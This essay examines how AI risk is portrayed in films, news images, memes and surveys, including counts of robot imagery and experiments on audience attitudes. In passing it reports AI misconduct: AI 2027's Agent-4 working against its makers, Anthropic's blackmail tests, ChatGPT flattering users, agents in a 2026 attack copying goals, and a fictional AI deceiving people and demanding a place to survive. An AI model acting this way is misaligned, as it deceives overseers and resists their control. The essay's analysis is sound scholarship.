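| Kasirzadeh | Many minor culprits, such as hackers | A trigger, which may be small | Many, with no obvious connection | Repairing institutions before the trigger |
| The three insurers | None | Several dull meetings | The flooded street | A law that binds every firm |

A sudden AI catastrophe has nearly everything a film needs, including something like a villain, which a gradual one lacks. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and involving many agents, with no single defining event, which is close to a description of the stories producers reject.

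The lack of a visible victim may be a more serious obstacle to dramatising these harms than the lack of a villain. In the comfortable version of the scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment*, people have lost the ability to decide how their society develops, but on screen they would look well fed and amused.

### The stories that experts miss

Before she complained about pictures of sentient robots, Jennifer Chubb, an adviser to Better Images of AI, had asked researchers which stories about AI were missing. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (Chubb, Reed and Cowling, 2022), the team held online interviews in the summer of 2020 with 25 academics from fields including computing, literature and education. The interviewers asked which stories about AI people commonly tell, how far these differ from reality, who tells them, and which are absent.

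The experts mentioned *The Terminator* more than any other film, followed by *2001*. They thought the usual stories went to extremes, with AI either solving every problem or destroying everyone. One expected the future to be "more like Google than like The Terminator". Several pointed out that designers and operators seldom appear in the films, which turns a story about people's decisions into one about humans against machines. Another blamed HAL's murders in *2001* on an "error of specification".

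The experts mostly wanted small stories, about gardening, care for the elderly, bird migration, music lessons or unfair treatment by an algorithm. One of them said that the world was going through "a little bit of a 'story crisis'", though Chubb and colleagues doubt that "crisis" is the right word for something so long-lasting. Few of these stories would fill the gap that Christiano and Kulveit leave. A story about a gardening robot can correct the impression that AI is murderous without giving anyone an idea of structural risk. Many of the experts thought that talk of superintelligence distracted people from present problems, and some would probably have said the same about a slow loss of human control.

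The interviews are evidence of what a small group of academics believed, and Chubb and colleagues say that they did not study the stories themselves. The questions also assumed that some stories dominate. The interviews took place two years before ChatGPT, when it was easier to say, as one participant did, that no AI system could do anything like what most humans can. In March 2026, speakers at a Reuters Institute event were still discussing what journalists leave out, according to *The AI stories we tell* (2026).

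### What writers have added

Suzy Shepherd's short film *Writing Doom* (2024) is about the difficulty of dramatising AI risk. It won a Future of Life Institute competition for work explaining superintelligence. In the film, television writers have to make an artificial superintelligence the villain of their next season, and a newcomer with a doctorate in machine learning raises the familiar objections to plots about evil machines and wars that people can win. Shepherd films their argument, so the conflict is among the writers and the audience learns as they do. But the threat they discuss is still a single powerful agent, so the film conveys a machine's indifference to people much better than it conveys slow, collective harm.

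*AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published online in 2025, is a forecast written as a story. It follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, almost month by month as it races a Chinese rival and uses each AI model to help build the next. Much of the pressure is structural, because each side fears what the other will do if it slows down. Jedlička thinks this rivalry may make the story closer to reality than the gradual scenarios, which assume that AI spreads in much the same way everywhere. But *AI 2027* also has dramatic events that the gradual scenarios lack. A model called Agent-4 works against its makers, somebody leaks the evidence to the press, and a committee must decide whether to keep using it. Readers can choose between two endings. In one, the committee carries on and AI eventually kills almost everyone with biological weapons.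 In the other, the committee slows down. The choice makes the story gripping, and it suggests that a single vote decides the outcome.

Satirists have usually dramatised slow, collective harms by adding a culprit. Adam McKay's *Don't Look Up* (2021) is an allegory of climate change in which astronomers discover a comet that will hit Earth in about six months. A comet has a size, an arrival date and a way to stop it, and warming has none of these in the same simple sense. McKay also invents a technology billionaire who persuades the president to call off a mission to deflect the comet so that he can mine it. In Jesse Armstrong's *Mountainhead* (2025), four rich friends spend a weekend in the mountains while fake videos, made with new AI tools on a platform that one of them owns, set off violence around the world. Thousands of people take part in the harm, but we see it mainly on the men's phones.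 The plot gets going when three of them try to murder the fourth.

Both satires show vanity and greed well, so they help correct the idea that technology develops by itself. They are less helpful for understanding the three insurers. A viewer could reasonably conclude that the solution is to replace the billionaire with a decent person, but that does not fix a structural problem.

### Fiction without a villain

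Writers on other subjects have managed without a villain, so one isn't strictly necessary. In John Steinbeck's *The Grapes of Wrath* (1939), a tenant farmer threatens to shoot the man whose tractor is about to knock down his house. The driver explains that he has his own children to feed, that his orders come from a bank, and that the bank gets its orders from the East. The farmer asks, "Who can we shoot?" The scene is frightening because there is nobody to shoot. Still, Steinbeck found it hard to do without a villain altogether, and has the landowners' agents call the bank a monster that men made but can't control. That comes close to the killer-robot image, except that readers know the monster is a metaphor for a bank.

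The television series *The Wire* (2002–2008) did the same for bureaucracy, and it dramatises Christiano's whimper better than any film about AI. Baltimore's police commanders demand lower crime figures, so their officers reclassify serious crimes as minor ones. A former policeman who becomes a teacher finds his school doing much the same with test scores. Removing the series' many murderers changes little, because others take over their drug corners. In the closing episode, younger characters move into the roles that older ones have left, which illustrates Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test.

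Climate change is even more diffuse, and Kim Stanley Robinson's novel *The Ministry for the Future* (2020) deals with it largely through officials, central bankers and the minutes of meetings. The book opens with a heatwave in India that kills millions, seen through an aid worker who survives. These deaths give readers a reason to care about the several hundred pages of monetary policy that follow. Robinson also includes terrorists who attack polluters, evidently because he didn't think meetings alone would hold readers' attention.

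*The Grapes of Wrath* and *The Wire* dramatise collective harm without a single villain by spending a long time with its victims. Steinbeck follows one family for a whole novel, and *The Wire* ran for 60 episodes. Readers look at the picture above a news article for about a second. The Terminator's face conveys a threat in that time, but a still from one of *The Wire*'s police meetings would show only uncomfortable officers looking at a map.

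## How often is AI pictured as a robot?

Newspapers illustrate many AI stories with ordinary photographs, such as officials looking at a map. This casts doubt on the complaint that killer-robot imagery dominates coverage, which critics have mostly supported with examples. Lock, in *The robot or the brain?*, a note on a planned research project, called the evidence for humanoid robots and brains in the news "anecdotal" and said that content analyses of AI images were lacking. A few researchers have since counted such images, but their results seem to contradict one another, partly because they counted different things.

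### Six German publications

The most careful count, *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?* (Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues, 2025), covers four German daily newspapers (*Süddeutsche Zeitung*, *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, *Die Welt* and *taz*) and two weeklies (*Die Zeit* and *Der Spiegel*). It includes illustrated articles with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the headline or subtitle, published in 2019 or between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and October 2023. The sample contains 589 articles with 818 images.

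Three trained coders recorded what each image was meant to show, such as AI itself, people involved in the story, or the article's author. Then they recorded the objects in it, such as a person, a robot, a computer or a building, so a picture of a scientist beside a robot had two objects. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues measured the coders' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when coders always agree and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. Alpha ranged from 0.74 to 1 for the objects and simple facts such as the date, which is high enough to trust the broad pattern.

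People were the largest group, at 44 per cent of objects in 2019 and 45 per cent in 2022/23. Most were pictured because the story was about them. Scientists, managers and artists were the most common professions. Robots fell from 16 to 7 per cent of objects, while computers rose from 9 to 13 per cent. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues suggest that journalists began to think of AI as an ordinary computer program once they had used ChatGPT.

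These percentages are shares of objects, not of images, which makes robots look rarer than they were. If four pictures each show a person and one also shows a robot, robots are one object in five but appear in one picture in four. Under the study's *Codebook on Visualizations of Artificial Intelligence in News Media Coverage* (2024), coders recorded each type of object only once per image, so the 67 robots counted in 2022/23 should correspond to 67 images. The table uses this rule to convert the published figures, so its shares of images are approximate.

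| | 2019 | 2022/23 |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 150 | 668 |
| Objects recorded | 219 | 1,009 |
| People, as a share of objects | 44% | 45% |
| People, as a share of images | 64% | 68% |
| Robots, as a share of objects | 16% | 7% |
| Robots, as a share of images | 23% | 10% |
| Images meant to show AI itself | 37% | 23% |
| Robots, as a share of images meant to show AI itself | at most 63% | at most 44% |

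The last row, which gives robots as a share of the pictures of AI itself, bears most directly on the critics' complaint. Counting images gives about 35 out of 56 in 2019 and 67 out of 154 in 2022/23. These are upper limits, because some of the robots were probably in pictures that the coders treated as showing people, such as an inventor with her machine. The share can't be found by dividing the 16 per cent for robots by the 37 per cent for pictures of AI itself, because the first figure is a share of objects and the second a share of images.

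So the critics have a point, since an editor who wants a picture of AI itself, rather than of somebody in the story, may well choose a robot. But editors usually don't want a picture of AI itself, and they wanted one less often in 2022/23 than in 2019.

After ChatGPT's release, the share of images with robots fell by more than half, but the number of robot images rose from about 35 to 67 because these publications printed more than four times as many pictures with AI stories. A regular reader would therefore have seen more robots than before.

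Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues also checked whether robot images matched the topics of the stories they appeared with, and found no striking mismatch. Robots made up the largest share of objects in stories about reinforcement learning, a way of training a system by rewarding it that engineers often use for real robots. In stories about generative AI, which produces text or pictures, only 8 per cent of objects were robots.

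That conclusion looks too generous to the editors, because there were many more stories about generative AI. The percentages in the study's table imply about 37 robots with those stories, 20 with stories about AI in general, and 3 with stories about reinforcement learning. (They imply 72 robots in total instead of 67, so these numbers are approximate too.) Mustaklem compared a robot on a story about language models to a pear on a story about apples. Few of the German publications' stories about generative AI had that mismatch, but those stories had about half of the robots.

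The study covers only respected national print publications. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues warn against applying its results to other kinds of media or other countries. They left out tabloids because an early search turned up few illustrated articles about AI in them, so the study doesn't cover papers like the *Daily Star*.

### Counts that seem to disagree

Kong's *Artificial intelligence in news photographs* (2019), a short conference paper, compared the *New York Times* with *China Daily*. According to a summary by Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues, people appeared in 72 per cent of the *New York Times*'s images of AI and 85 per cent of *China Daily*'s. People appeared in about two-thirds of the German images, not far below the *New York Times* figure. The German figures of 44 and 45 per cent are lower because they are not shares of images. Kong also found that pictures of AI applications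 typically showed humanoid robots. Both studies therefore found many people, and robots were prominent among the pictures of AI itself.

*The thousand faces of images in AI news* (Zhai, Guo and colleagues, 2025) is harder to reconcile with this. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues report that robots were the most common type of image in this study and became more common between 2015 and 2019. The images came from AITopics, a large collection of articles about AI maintained by a scientific society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Zhai and colleagues used a neural network to turn each image into a list of numbers and a second program to sort images with similar numbers into ten groups, rather than asking people to code the images. They then interpreted what the groups showed.

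With this method, the most common type of picture depends on how finely the software divides everything else. Suppose that 100 pictures include 20 of robots and 60 of people, and the software sorts the people into portraits, speakers, crowds and office scenes, with 15 in each. Robots are then the largest group, although three times as many pictures show people. It is unclear whether this happened, but it could have. An earlier study, *The gendered lens of AI* (Chen, Zhai and Sun, 2024), applied the same method to AITopics pictures that contained a single face. Five of the software's seven groups were mainly ordinary pictures of people, such as celebrities, people giving talks, and people doing things indoors or outdoors.

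Chen and colleagues' study also allows a rough check on the number of robots. They collected 95,833 images published between 2010 and 2022, the same collection that Zhai and colleagues used. Software found exactly one face in 28,199 of the images, and a second program judged 21,595 of those faces to be human. The other faces, about 6,600, belonged to robots, cartoon characters and the like, so human faces outnumbered them by more than three to one.

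This figure misses any robot without a recognisable face and every picture with more than one face, so it is not a count of robots. The program that separated human from other faces was also unreliable. Its precision was 0.64, so over a third of the pictures it put in the category under test didn't belong there.

The type of outlet probably matters too. AITopics includes technology websites, social media and knowledge-sharing platforms, and only 39 per cent of Chen and colleagues' single-face images came from news media. A technology site explaining a new method may have nobody to photograph, while a newspaper covering a new law can use a picture of the minister.

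The studies also cover different periods. The rise that Zhai and colleagues found ended in 2019, when the German study began, so robots may have become more common until about then and less common afterwards. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues complain that Zhai and colleagues neither list all the outlets nor explain the automatic coding in detail, so it is hard to say which of these differences matters most.

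### Stock libraries, searches and image generators

Critics who say that robots are everywhere are often looking at stock libraries rather than newspapers. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology searched Shutterstock for "artificial intelligence" and found humanoids or robots in 11 of the first 20 results. That 55 per cent falls between the German upper limits of 63 and 44 per cent for pictures of AI itself. With only 20 pictures this may be a coincidence, but similar figures are to be expected because someone who types "artificial intelligence" into a stock library is asking for a picture of AI itself. A photograph of a minister announcing an AI law is more likely to come up in a search for her name.

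The same article, AI as Normal Technology's *Generative AI models generate AI hype*, described a test of Stable Diffusion, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions, soon after its 2022 release. The testers gave it four descriptions, such as "artificial intelligence in healthcare" and "cover image for a news article on artificial intelligence", and made 20 pictures from each. Over 90 per cent of the pictures for each description contained humanoids. For healthcare and for science, only one picture in 20 had anything to do with the subject.

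When the testers asked for "machine learning" instead, the robots disappeared, although most of the results were unusable for other reasons. Most recent AI is machine learning, so this suggests that the program had learned to associate robots with the words "artificial intelligence" rather than with the technology. The testers suspected that it had learned this from stock photographs, since image generators sometimes reproduce a stock library's watermark. They got more suitable pictures by describing an actual scene, such as a doctor looking at a scan on a computer.

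These figures support the critics most clearly, but they come from one early image generator and one page of search results. Newer generators may behave differently. The figures also show which images are available rather than which ones editors publish. In the German study, robots appeared in 10 per cent of the images, even though a picture editor who searched a stock library at about that time might have found them in half of the first results.

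Evidence from other places where people see pictures of AI is mostly anecdotal. Better Images of AI invites people to type "AI images" into a search engine and notice the pattern, but search results change with the date and the user, so this is not a count. The organisation makes the same complaint about marketing, again without figures.

Tania Duarte, who leads Better Images of AI, says in Wodecki's *AI's image problem* that some larger media outlets now choose their pictures more carefully, while bloggers and YouTubers are using image generators to bring the old clichés back. If she is right, newspaper pictures could be improving while those people see elsewhere get worse, which a study of newspapers alone would miss.

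### After October 2023

The German study and Zhai and colleagues' paper both came out in 2025, but neither covers pictures published after October 2023. A study of eight German outlets after the launch of ChatGPT was still unfinished when Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues wrote. Evidence about later pictures is weaker. *Robots and Code* (Krause, 2024), a case study, found science-fiction clichés such as robots in the pictures that quality media in Germany used to illustrate the risks of AI between January and September 2024. A case study can show that such pictures still appear but not how often, and we would most expect to find them in stories about risk.

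The impression that robots dominate pictures of AI has persisted despite the counts. Two days after the German study came out, AIhub's *Images of AI between fiction and function* (2025) described images of AI as "monopolizing the sensory field through which AI is perceived" and reinforcing science-fiction clichés. HIIG's *Forget the “killing machine”* (March 2026) criticised a *Der Spiegel* cover story for presenting AI as a potential killing machine, a complaint about the magazine's words as much as its pictures. The German study gives each image the same weight, although a cover reaches far more people than a small picture on an inside page.

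### How many of the robots are killers?

None of these counts separates hostile robots from friendly ones. Many robots in stock pictures are harmless. AI Myths' *AI equals shiny humanoid robots* makes fun of robots that type on keyboards, use calculators or wear headphones like call-centre staff.

In the German study, robots appeared in about 10 per cent of the images in 2022/23, so hostile robots can't have appeared in more than that. The coders also had a category for weapons and scenes of war, and the percentages imply that they recorded only one such object in each period. They might not have recorded a gun separately if a robot was holding it, but the figure suggests that armed robots were very rare.

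Meinungsmonitor Künstliche Intelligenz, a German project that monitors public opinion about AI, used software to sort 4,968 articles from 2018 to 2021 into 25 topics. It summarized the result in the title of its 2022 report, *Everything, but hardly any science fiction*. The study looked at what articles were mainly about and didn't count phrases, so it would miss a passing joke about Skynet in a story on business software.

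German editors did not rely on robots to illustrate danger either. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues recorded whether each image, together with its caption and headline, referred to a risk of AI such as surveillance or job losses. The share that did so rose from 26 per cent in 2019 to 39 per cent in 2022/23, while the share of images showing robots fell from 23 to 10 per cent.

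## What imagery has appeared since ChatGPT?

Robots' share of AI pictures in the German press fell after ChatGPT came out, and editors could now show ChatGPT itself instead. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues found that ChatGPT and computer chips each made up 19 per cent of the computer-related objects in the pictures from 2022/23. That is about 25 appearances each, compared with 67 for robots.

Other images of AI have spread since ChatGPT's release. Their origins are fairly easy to date, but it is much harder to tell how common they are, because the counts of newspaper pictures end in October 2023. Each image makes some kinds of AI failure easier to imagine and others harder.

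### Chat windows and sparkles

A screenshot of a chat window shows what most people use. It suits failures in which one person trusts a bad answer, such as when lawyers filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. It doesn't suit agents, which can work for days without anyone typing to them. A company's logo shows who made a product but not what happened, since an editor can put the same logo on a story about a medical discovery or a lawsuit.

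Software companies prefer the sparkle, a small four-pointed star that marks AI features. Pozos and Schmidt, who both work at Google, trace the company's use of it in *All That Sparkles Is AI* to 2016, before ChatGPT, when it appeared on a feature that helped people find documents. Google standardised the design in 2023 and had nearly 100 icons containing a sparkle in 2024. Fast Company Middle East also found sparkles in Zoom, Photoshop and Grammarly, and Cloudscape (2024), the design guidelines from Amazon's cloud business, calls the sparkle the "consolidated symbol" for generative AI. The sparkle's spread is well documented, though mostly by companies that use it.

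Some of the first sparkles in branding were on cleaning products, and Pozos and Schmidt say the symbol still suggests something clean, new or special. Zoom's lead product designer told Fast Company Middle East that it captures the "almost magical quality of AI". In December 2023, the blog Elezea quoted Jane Solomon of the reference site Emojipedia, who said the technology "can seem like magic if you don't understand how it works".

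In Google's studies, with 2,000 participants in eight countries, people recognised that the sparkle icon meant AI. But they had no consistent idea of what AI meant, and could not tell whether a program was making a prediction from data or generating new text. This matters to someone planning a holiday, because a program that predicts air fares can get them wrong, but one that generates text can also invent a hotel.

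On Google's travel pages, the sparkle marks AI-generated results. It could usefully warn people that these results may contain ordinary errors, but it looks like an advertisement. At least one participant was unimpressed and said, "I only care if it's right." Pozos and Schmidt report whether people recognised the icon but not whether it made them more trusting, so we don't know whether sparkles make people careless.

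### Voices and orbs

A voice assistant has no face, so designers often represent it with a glowing shape, as *2001: A Space Odyssey* did with HAL's red lens in 1968. OpenAI gave ChatGPT a voice in 2023, and in 2024 its more advanced voice mode appeared on screen as a shimmering blue ball.

Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013) is the best-known forerunner. In it, a lonely man falls in love with Samantha, an operating system he knows only as a voice. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, invited the comparison in May 2024 by posting the word "her" on the day the company demonstrated a more expressive voice for ChatGPT. Scarlett Johansson, who played Samantha, complained that one of ChatGPT's voices sounded like hers. OpenAI said it had used another actress but withdrew the voice.

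The film *Her* makes emotional dependence easier to understand than any picture of a robot does. The glowing ball by itself shows only that something is listening. When Theodore asks, Samantha tells him she is talking to 8,316 other people and loves 641 of them. She means him no harm, but she later leaves with the other operating systems. Because the film presents her love as real, though, it may encourage people to believe a chatbot that says it loves them.

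### The shoggoth

AI researchers and enthusiasts have their own monster, the shoggoth, a shapeless creature from H. P. Lovecraft's story *At the Mountains of Madness* (1936). On 30 December 2022 a Twitter user called Tetraspace posted a crude drawing of two nearly identical shoggoths covered in eyes and tentacles. One was the language model GPT-3. The other, labelled "GPT-3 + RLHF", wore a small smiling mask. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and the model learns to give the sort they prefer. According to Hedonic Escalator's *The LLM shoggoth meme is weirder than you think*, Tetraspace wanted a recognisable image of something inhuman and incomprehensible.

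For *Shoggoth with Smiley Face*, Goujon and Ricci collected 1,271 posts on X that linked shoggoths with AI, along with 630 images. The earliest comparisons were about pictures. In 2015 a Reddit user asked whether one of Google's programs had created a shoggoth when it produced a many-eyed animal. Tetraspace later compared the monster with the language model itself, and posts multiplied from February 2023.

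That month, another artist drew a version that explained how developers train a chatbot. The monster's body stood for the enormous quantity of text the model first learns from, a human face for the smaller set of examples that prepares it for a particular task, and a yellow smiley ball for human feedback. Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, used this drawing in a series of posts that got nearly 700,000 views. Elon Musk also posted a shoggoth, which got 72,000 likes before he deleted it, according to Know Your Meme's *Shoggoth with Smiley Face*. Interest on X then declined, apart from a brief revival after a *New York Times* article. By then the monster was also available as a soft toy.

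Unlike the Terminator, the shoggoth conveys that a polite manner is weak evidence of how a system will behave in unfamiliar circumstances. It fits Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail tests quite well, because the trained behavior that the mask represents extended little beyond the ordinary chats used in safety training.

The drawing misleads people about training, though. It suggests that the real creature is still underneath, unchanged and perhaps waiting, but human feedback alters the same network that learned from the text. Clever prompts can sometimes bring back behaviour that training had suppressed, but this doesn't show that a hidden creature wants to get out. The training that the smiley face represents can also cause failures, as it did when ChatGPT learned to flatter people.

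Lovecraft's shoggoths are also slaves, and they help to destroy the civilisation that made them. Hedonic Escalator notes that people who use the image often omit this. The monster popular with AI researchers therefore comes from much the same plot as *R.U.R.*, though most people who share the image probably have only the tentacles in mind.

### Data centres and swarms

Data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI, give photographers something real to show. They became more prominent in January 2025, when OpenAI and its partners went to the White House to announce Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on them. In May 2026 Fortune ran a story about a Michigan farm town where construction of a giant OpenAI-Oracle data centre began weeks after the town voted it down. Stories like this show structural risk in a visible place, with people on opposite sides, which is unusual.

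Pictures of data centres make it easier to understand the cost of AI, who owns it and who has to live near the buildings it runs in, but they don't show how AI behaves. A row of servers looks the same whether the agents running on it are sorting invoices or breaking into another company's systems. A data centre also looks easy to switch off, but a company can run copies of the same model in many of them.

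The swarm is an image of many programs acting together. OpenAI gave the name to an experimental tool for coordinating agents in October 2024, and some accounts of the 2026 attack on Hugging Face describe the agents as a swarm. The image fits better than Skynet because bees can be dangerous without hating anyone, and the agents copied goals from one another. But it suggests that they all acted alike, when hundreds of them did not join the attack. It also leaves out the score the agents were pursuing and the managers who misunderstood the early warnings. Data centres and swarms both seem more common in AI coverage than in 2023, but that is only an impression.

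### Villains without bodies

Films had AI villains without bodies long before ChatGPT, including HAL, Skynet and Colossus, the defence computer that takes control of the world in *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970). The latest famous example is the Entity, in *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023) and *The Final Reckoning* (2025). It begins as a cyber weapon for sabotaging a Russian submarine, then becomes sentient, tricks the crew into sinking themselves with their own torpedo, and escapes into the world's computer networks.

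ChatGPT can't have inspired the Entity, because the first of the two films finished shooting in 2021. In Gizmodo's *Christopher McQuarrie Talks Dead Reckoning's Timely Villain*, the director recalls early story meetings in 2018, when he and Tom Cruise hesitated to make technology the villain. He thought the idea would have been "too intellectual for most people" a few years earlier. He later drew on his childhood fears of the Cold War to develop the idea.

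The first film is good at showing how an AI could deceive people without a body. The Entity imitates a colleague's voice over the radio and sends the hero into a fight, a trick that fraudsters can also play with voice-cloning software. Governments also compete to control the Entity, which is closer to misuse than to revolt. Even so, the film-makers gave it a human assassin for Cruise to fight. The critic Luke Buckmaster complained that the sequel dropped the earlier film's warning about AI and truth (Buckmaster, in *From dread to déjà vu*). In the sequel, the Entity seizes the world's nuclear weapons, as Skynet did, and demands access to a bunker where it can survive. The demand illustrates an instrumental goal, but in both films the danger begins when the machine becomes self-aware.

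Two films from early 2026 depict more ordinary fears. In *Mercy*, a detective accused of killing his wife has 90 minutes to prove his innocence to an AI judge. Lerman notes in a review that the detective once championed the system. His situation makes the danger of trusting a machine's verdict obvious. Real cases are less clear, because a human judge may accept a program's estimate of how likely someone is to reoffend. *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die* is about an AI apocalypse, but KQED's *Sam Rockwell Amusingly Battles an AI Apocalypse* describes a boyfriend who abandons real life for a virtual reality headset and pupils who never look up from their phones. These scenes come closer to showing gradual dependence than most films do.

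Robots still appear in films. *M3GAN 2.0* (2025) sets one android against another, and in *Tron: Ares* (2025) a computer program gets a human body. According to Moria's review *Mercy (2026)*, far fewer films predicted the arrival of AI once generative AI had arrived. That is one critic's impression, and the releases of 2025 and 2026 make it doubtful. *The Final Reckoning*, which features the Entity, also reached a much larger audience than *The AI Doc*, a 2026 documentary featuring interviews with leading figures in the field. It took $598.8 million at the box office, compared with $1.3 million for the documentary.

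### Did *Dead Reckoning* influence Biden?

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. That day, Boak and O'Brien (2023), in *Biden signing new AI order*, reported for the Associated Press that he had watched *Dead Reckoning* at Camp David with Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff. Reed told them that if Biden hadn't already been worried about AI, he "saw plenty more to worry about" in the film. Two days later, Fortune (2023) wrote that the Entity had "helped inspire" the order, which Reed had not said.

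Biden was interested in AI before the film opened in American cinemas in July. In June he told campaigners at a meeting about AI in San Francisco to take as long as they needed. His cabinet and his science advisers each discussed AI at two meetings before the order. He had also seen fake pictures of himself and his dog, and had heard software that could clone a voice from three seconds of speech. Boak and O'Brien connect his emphasis on labelling AI-generated material with these fakes, not with the film.

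The film may have increased his concern, but the evidence is one remark by an aide, which doesn't connect the film with any part of the order. The order required leading developers to share safety test results with the government, a rule that makes sense whether the danger is a sentient submarine or a program that helps people make weapons.

### Robots for sale

Pictures of robots may become more common again because people can now buy humanoid robots, and stories about those robots can reasonably show them. In 2024 the Chinese company Unitree offered its G1 robot from $16,000, and in October 2025 1X began taking orders for NEO, a household robot, at $20,000.

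The robots in the German newspapers had become more humanlike before either went on sale. Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues found that 80 per cent of the robots pictured in 2019 were humanoid, compared with 97 per cent in 2022/23. Newspapers were evidently not just reflecting the market, where most robots were factory arms and vacuum cleaners. Future counts will have to separate photographs of real products from androids that stand for AI in general, or growing sales of humanoid robots could be mistaken for a return to clichéd imagery.

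Pictures of real humanoid robots make physical accidents easier to imagine, such as a machine dropping a hot pan near a toddler. They may also mislead people about how independent the machines are. 1X has said its staff may remotely control its humanoid robot, NEO, when it can't do a chore by itself, so the danger in a customer's kitchen might be a stranger watching through the robot's cameras.

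## Do robot pictures and films change what people believe?

Critics of killer-robot imagery assume that it shapes what audiences believe. Several researchers have tested this by randomly assigning who sees a picture, reads a phrase or watches a film, but nearly all measured whether people support or trust AI, not what people think would make it go wrong.

### Swapping the picture

Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, came closest to testing the critics' assumption. In March 2020 they surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,936 American adults and gave everyone a short definition of AI. One group saw no picture with it. The other three saw either Apple's Siri logo and an Amazon Echo Dot, two friendly personal robots, or film villains (a Terminator, the Skynet logo and Ultron, a murderous robot from the Marvel films). In a separate random assignment,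 people read that AI could improve lives, that it "could spell the end of humanity", both statements or neither.

Everyone then rated how much they supported developing AI, publicly funding AI research, and banning AI. Bingaman and colleagues combined the answers into a score from 0 to 4. The pictures made no significant difference by themselves. Each picture group had about 500 people, so a gap of 0.16 points between two groups would probably have shown up. Any effect of a glance at the Terminator on support for AI is probably smaller than that.

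The text had a small effect. Average support was 2.59 among people who read only about the benefits and 2.41 among those who read only about the dangers. The pictures seemed to matter a little when they matched the text. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who saw Siri and the Echo and read about the benefits, and lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw the film villains and read about the dangers. That gap overstates the effect of the pictures, because the two groups also read different text. They were also the highest and lowest of 16 groups of about 120 people each, and chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.3 points between the two.

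A picture of the Terminator above an article about human extinction may make readers slightly more hostile to AI than the article alone, while the same picture above an article about hospital software may have no effect. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people may not have known what opinion the pictures were supposed to imply. Pictures can affect opinion on other subjects. In *A Clearer Picture*, Powell, Boomgaarden and colleagues experimented with news about war and found that images alone had stronger effects than text alone. That result may not apply to the Terminator, because war photographs show real events and readers know the Terminator is fictional.

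Critics could reasonably reply that one glance is a poor test, because their complaint is about years of seeing the same pictures. Someone who has already seen the Terminator a hundred times may not be influenced by seeing it again. The experiment can't distinguish people whom such pictures never influenced from people whom they influenced long ago. The definition may also have hidden an effect, because everyone was told that people sometimes describe AI as "computers being able to think for themselves", which is much the same idea that critics blame on the pictures.

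### The words "killer robots"

The best-known argument about frightening language is over autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a ban call them killer robots, and opponents have accused the campaigners of scaremongering.

In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter tested whether wording changed people's opinions of autonomous weapons, in a survey of 1,000 Americans described on the blog Duck of Minerva. Half were asked about the weapons in dry military language, and the other half were asked about "lethal robots". A second question, about the proposed ban, used either "fully autonomous weapons" or "killer robots". Most people opposed the weapons whichever words they read, and nearly 40 per cent were strongly opposed. The differences between the halves were within the survey's margin of error. With 500 people in each half, a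 difference would have had to reach about 6 percentage points to be statistically significant, so Carpenter could have missed a small effect.

A reader of her post raised the opposite worry, that the phrase might make a serious issue sound like a comic book. Carpenter replied that she had wanted to test both possibilities and had found little effect either way. The phrase could still have frightened some people and made others laugh, with the two effects canceling out in the average.

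Carpenter and Kevin Young repeated the test in a study published in 2018 and summarised on the political science site Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, and again found that calling them killer robots made no significant difference. They also asked which hit science fiction films and series people had seen, including several about killer robots. Half the sample answered this after the questions about weapons. The other half answered it first, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, but this priming made no significant difference to the sample as a whole.

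When people explained their views in their own words, only a few mentioned science fiction. Most gave moral or practical reasons for not letting machines decide to kill. According to openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter*, Carpenter found opposition most concentrated among highly educated people, well-informed people and the military. We would not expect these groups to oppose a weapon merely because its name reminded them of a film.

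Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, argued in 2016 that Carpenter's survey had made opposition to autonomous weapons look firmer than it was. According to Carpenter's critical reply on Duck of Minerva, when Horowitz asked a neutral question, 48 per cent of respondents opposed the weapons, 38 per cent supported them and 15 per cent were unsure. He asked other respondents to assume that the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives, and they were somewhat less opposed. He concluded that opposition depends on the circumstances.

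Carpenter objected that Horowitz had given people only reasons to approve. If he had asked them to imagine weapons that malfunctioned or killed civilians, opposition would presumably have risen. Her criticism is fair if the aim is to find out what people think before anyone persuades them. Horowitz's result is still informative about killer-robot imagery, because his respondents reacted to what a weapon would do, whereas Carpenter's hardly reacted to what it was called. The samples and questions differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

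### Science fiction fans

Carpenter and Young did find one connection with films, but only among the most dedicated science fiction viewers. These viewers were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and more opposed still if they had answered the questions about films first. Their greater opposition could have come from the films, or from whatever made them like such films. The effect of question order is better evidence, because the researchers assigned the order at random. It suggests that thinking about films does affect how fans answer. But the fans were a small part of the sample, and a pattern that appears in only one small group is more likely to be a fluke.

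Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, found no link between watching science fiction and support for AI. If science fiction generally made people wary of AI, its viewers should support it less. The researchers re-interviewed 1,205 people from the 2020 picture experiment that autumn and took account of age, education, politics and other differences. People who often watched science fiction had been no more or less supportive of AI than others in March, and their support had changed no differently by the autumn.

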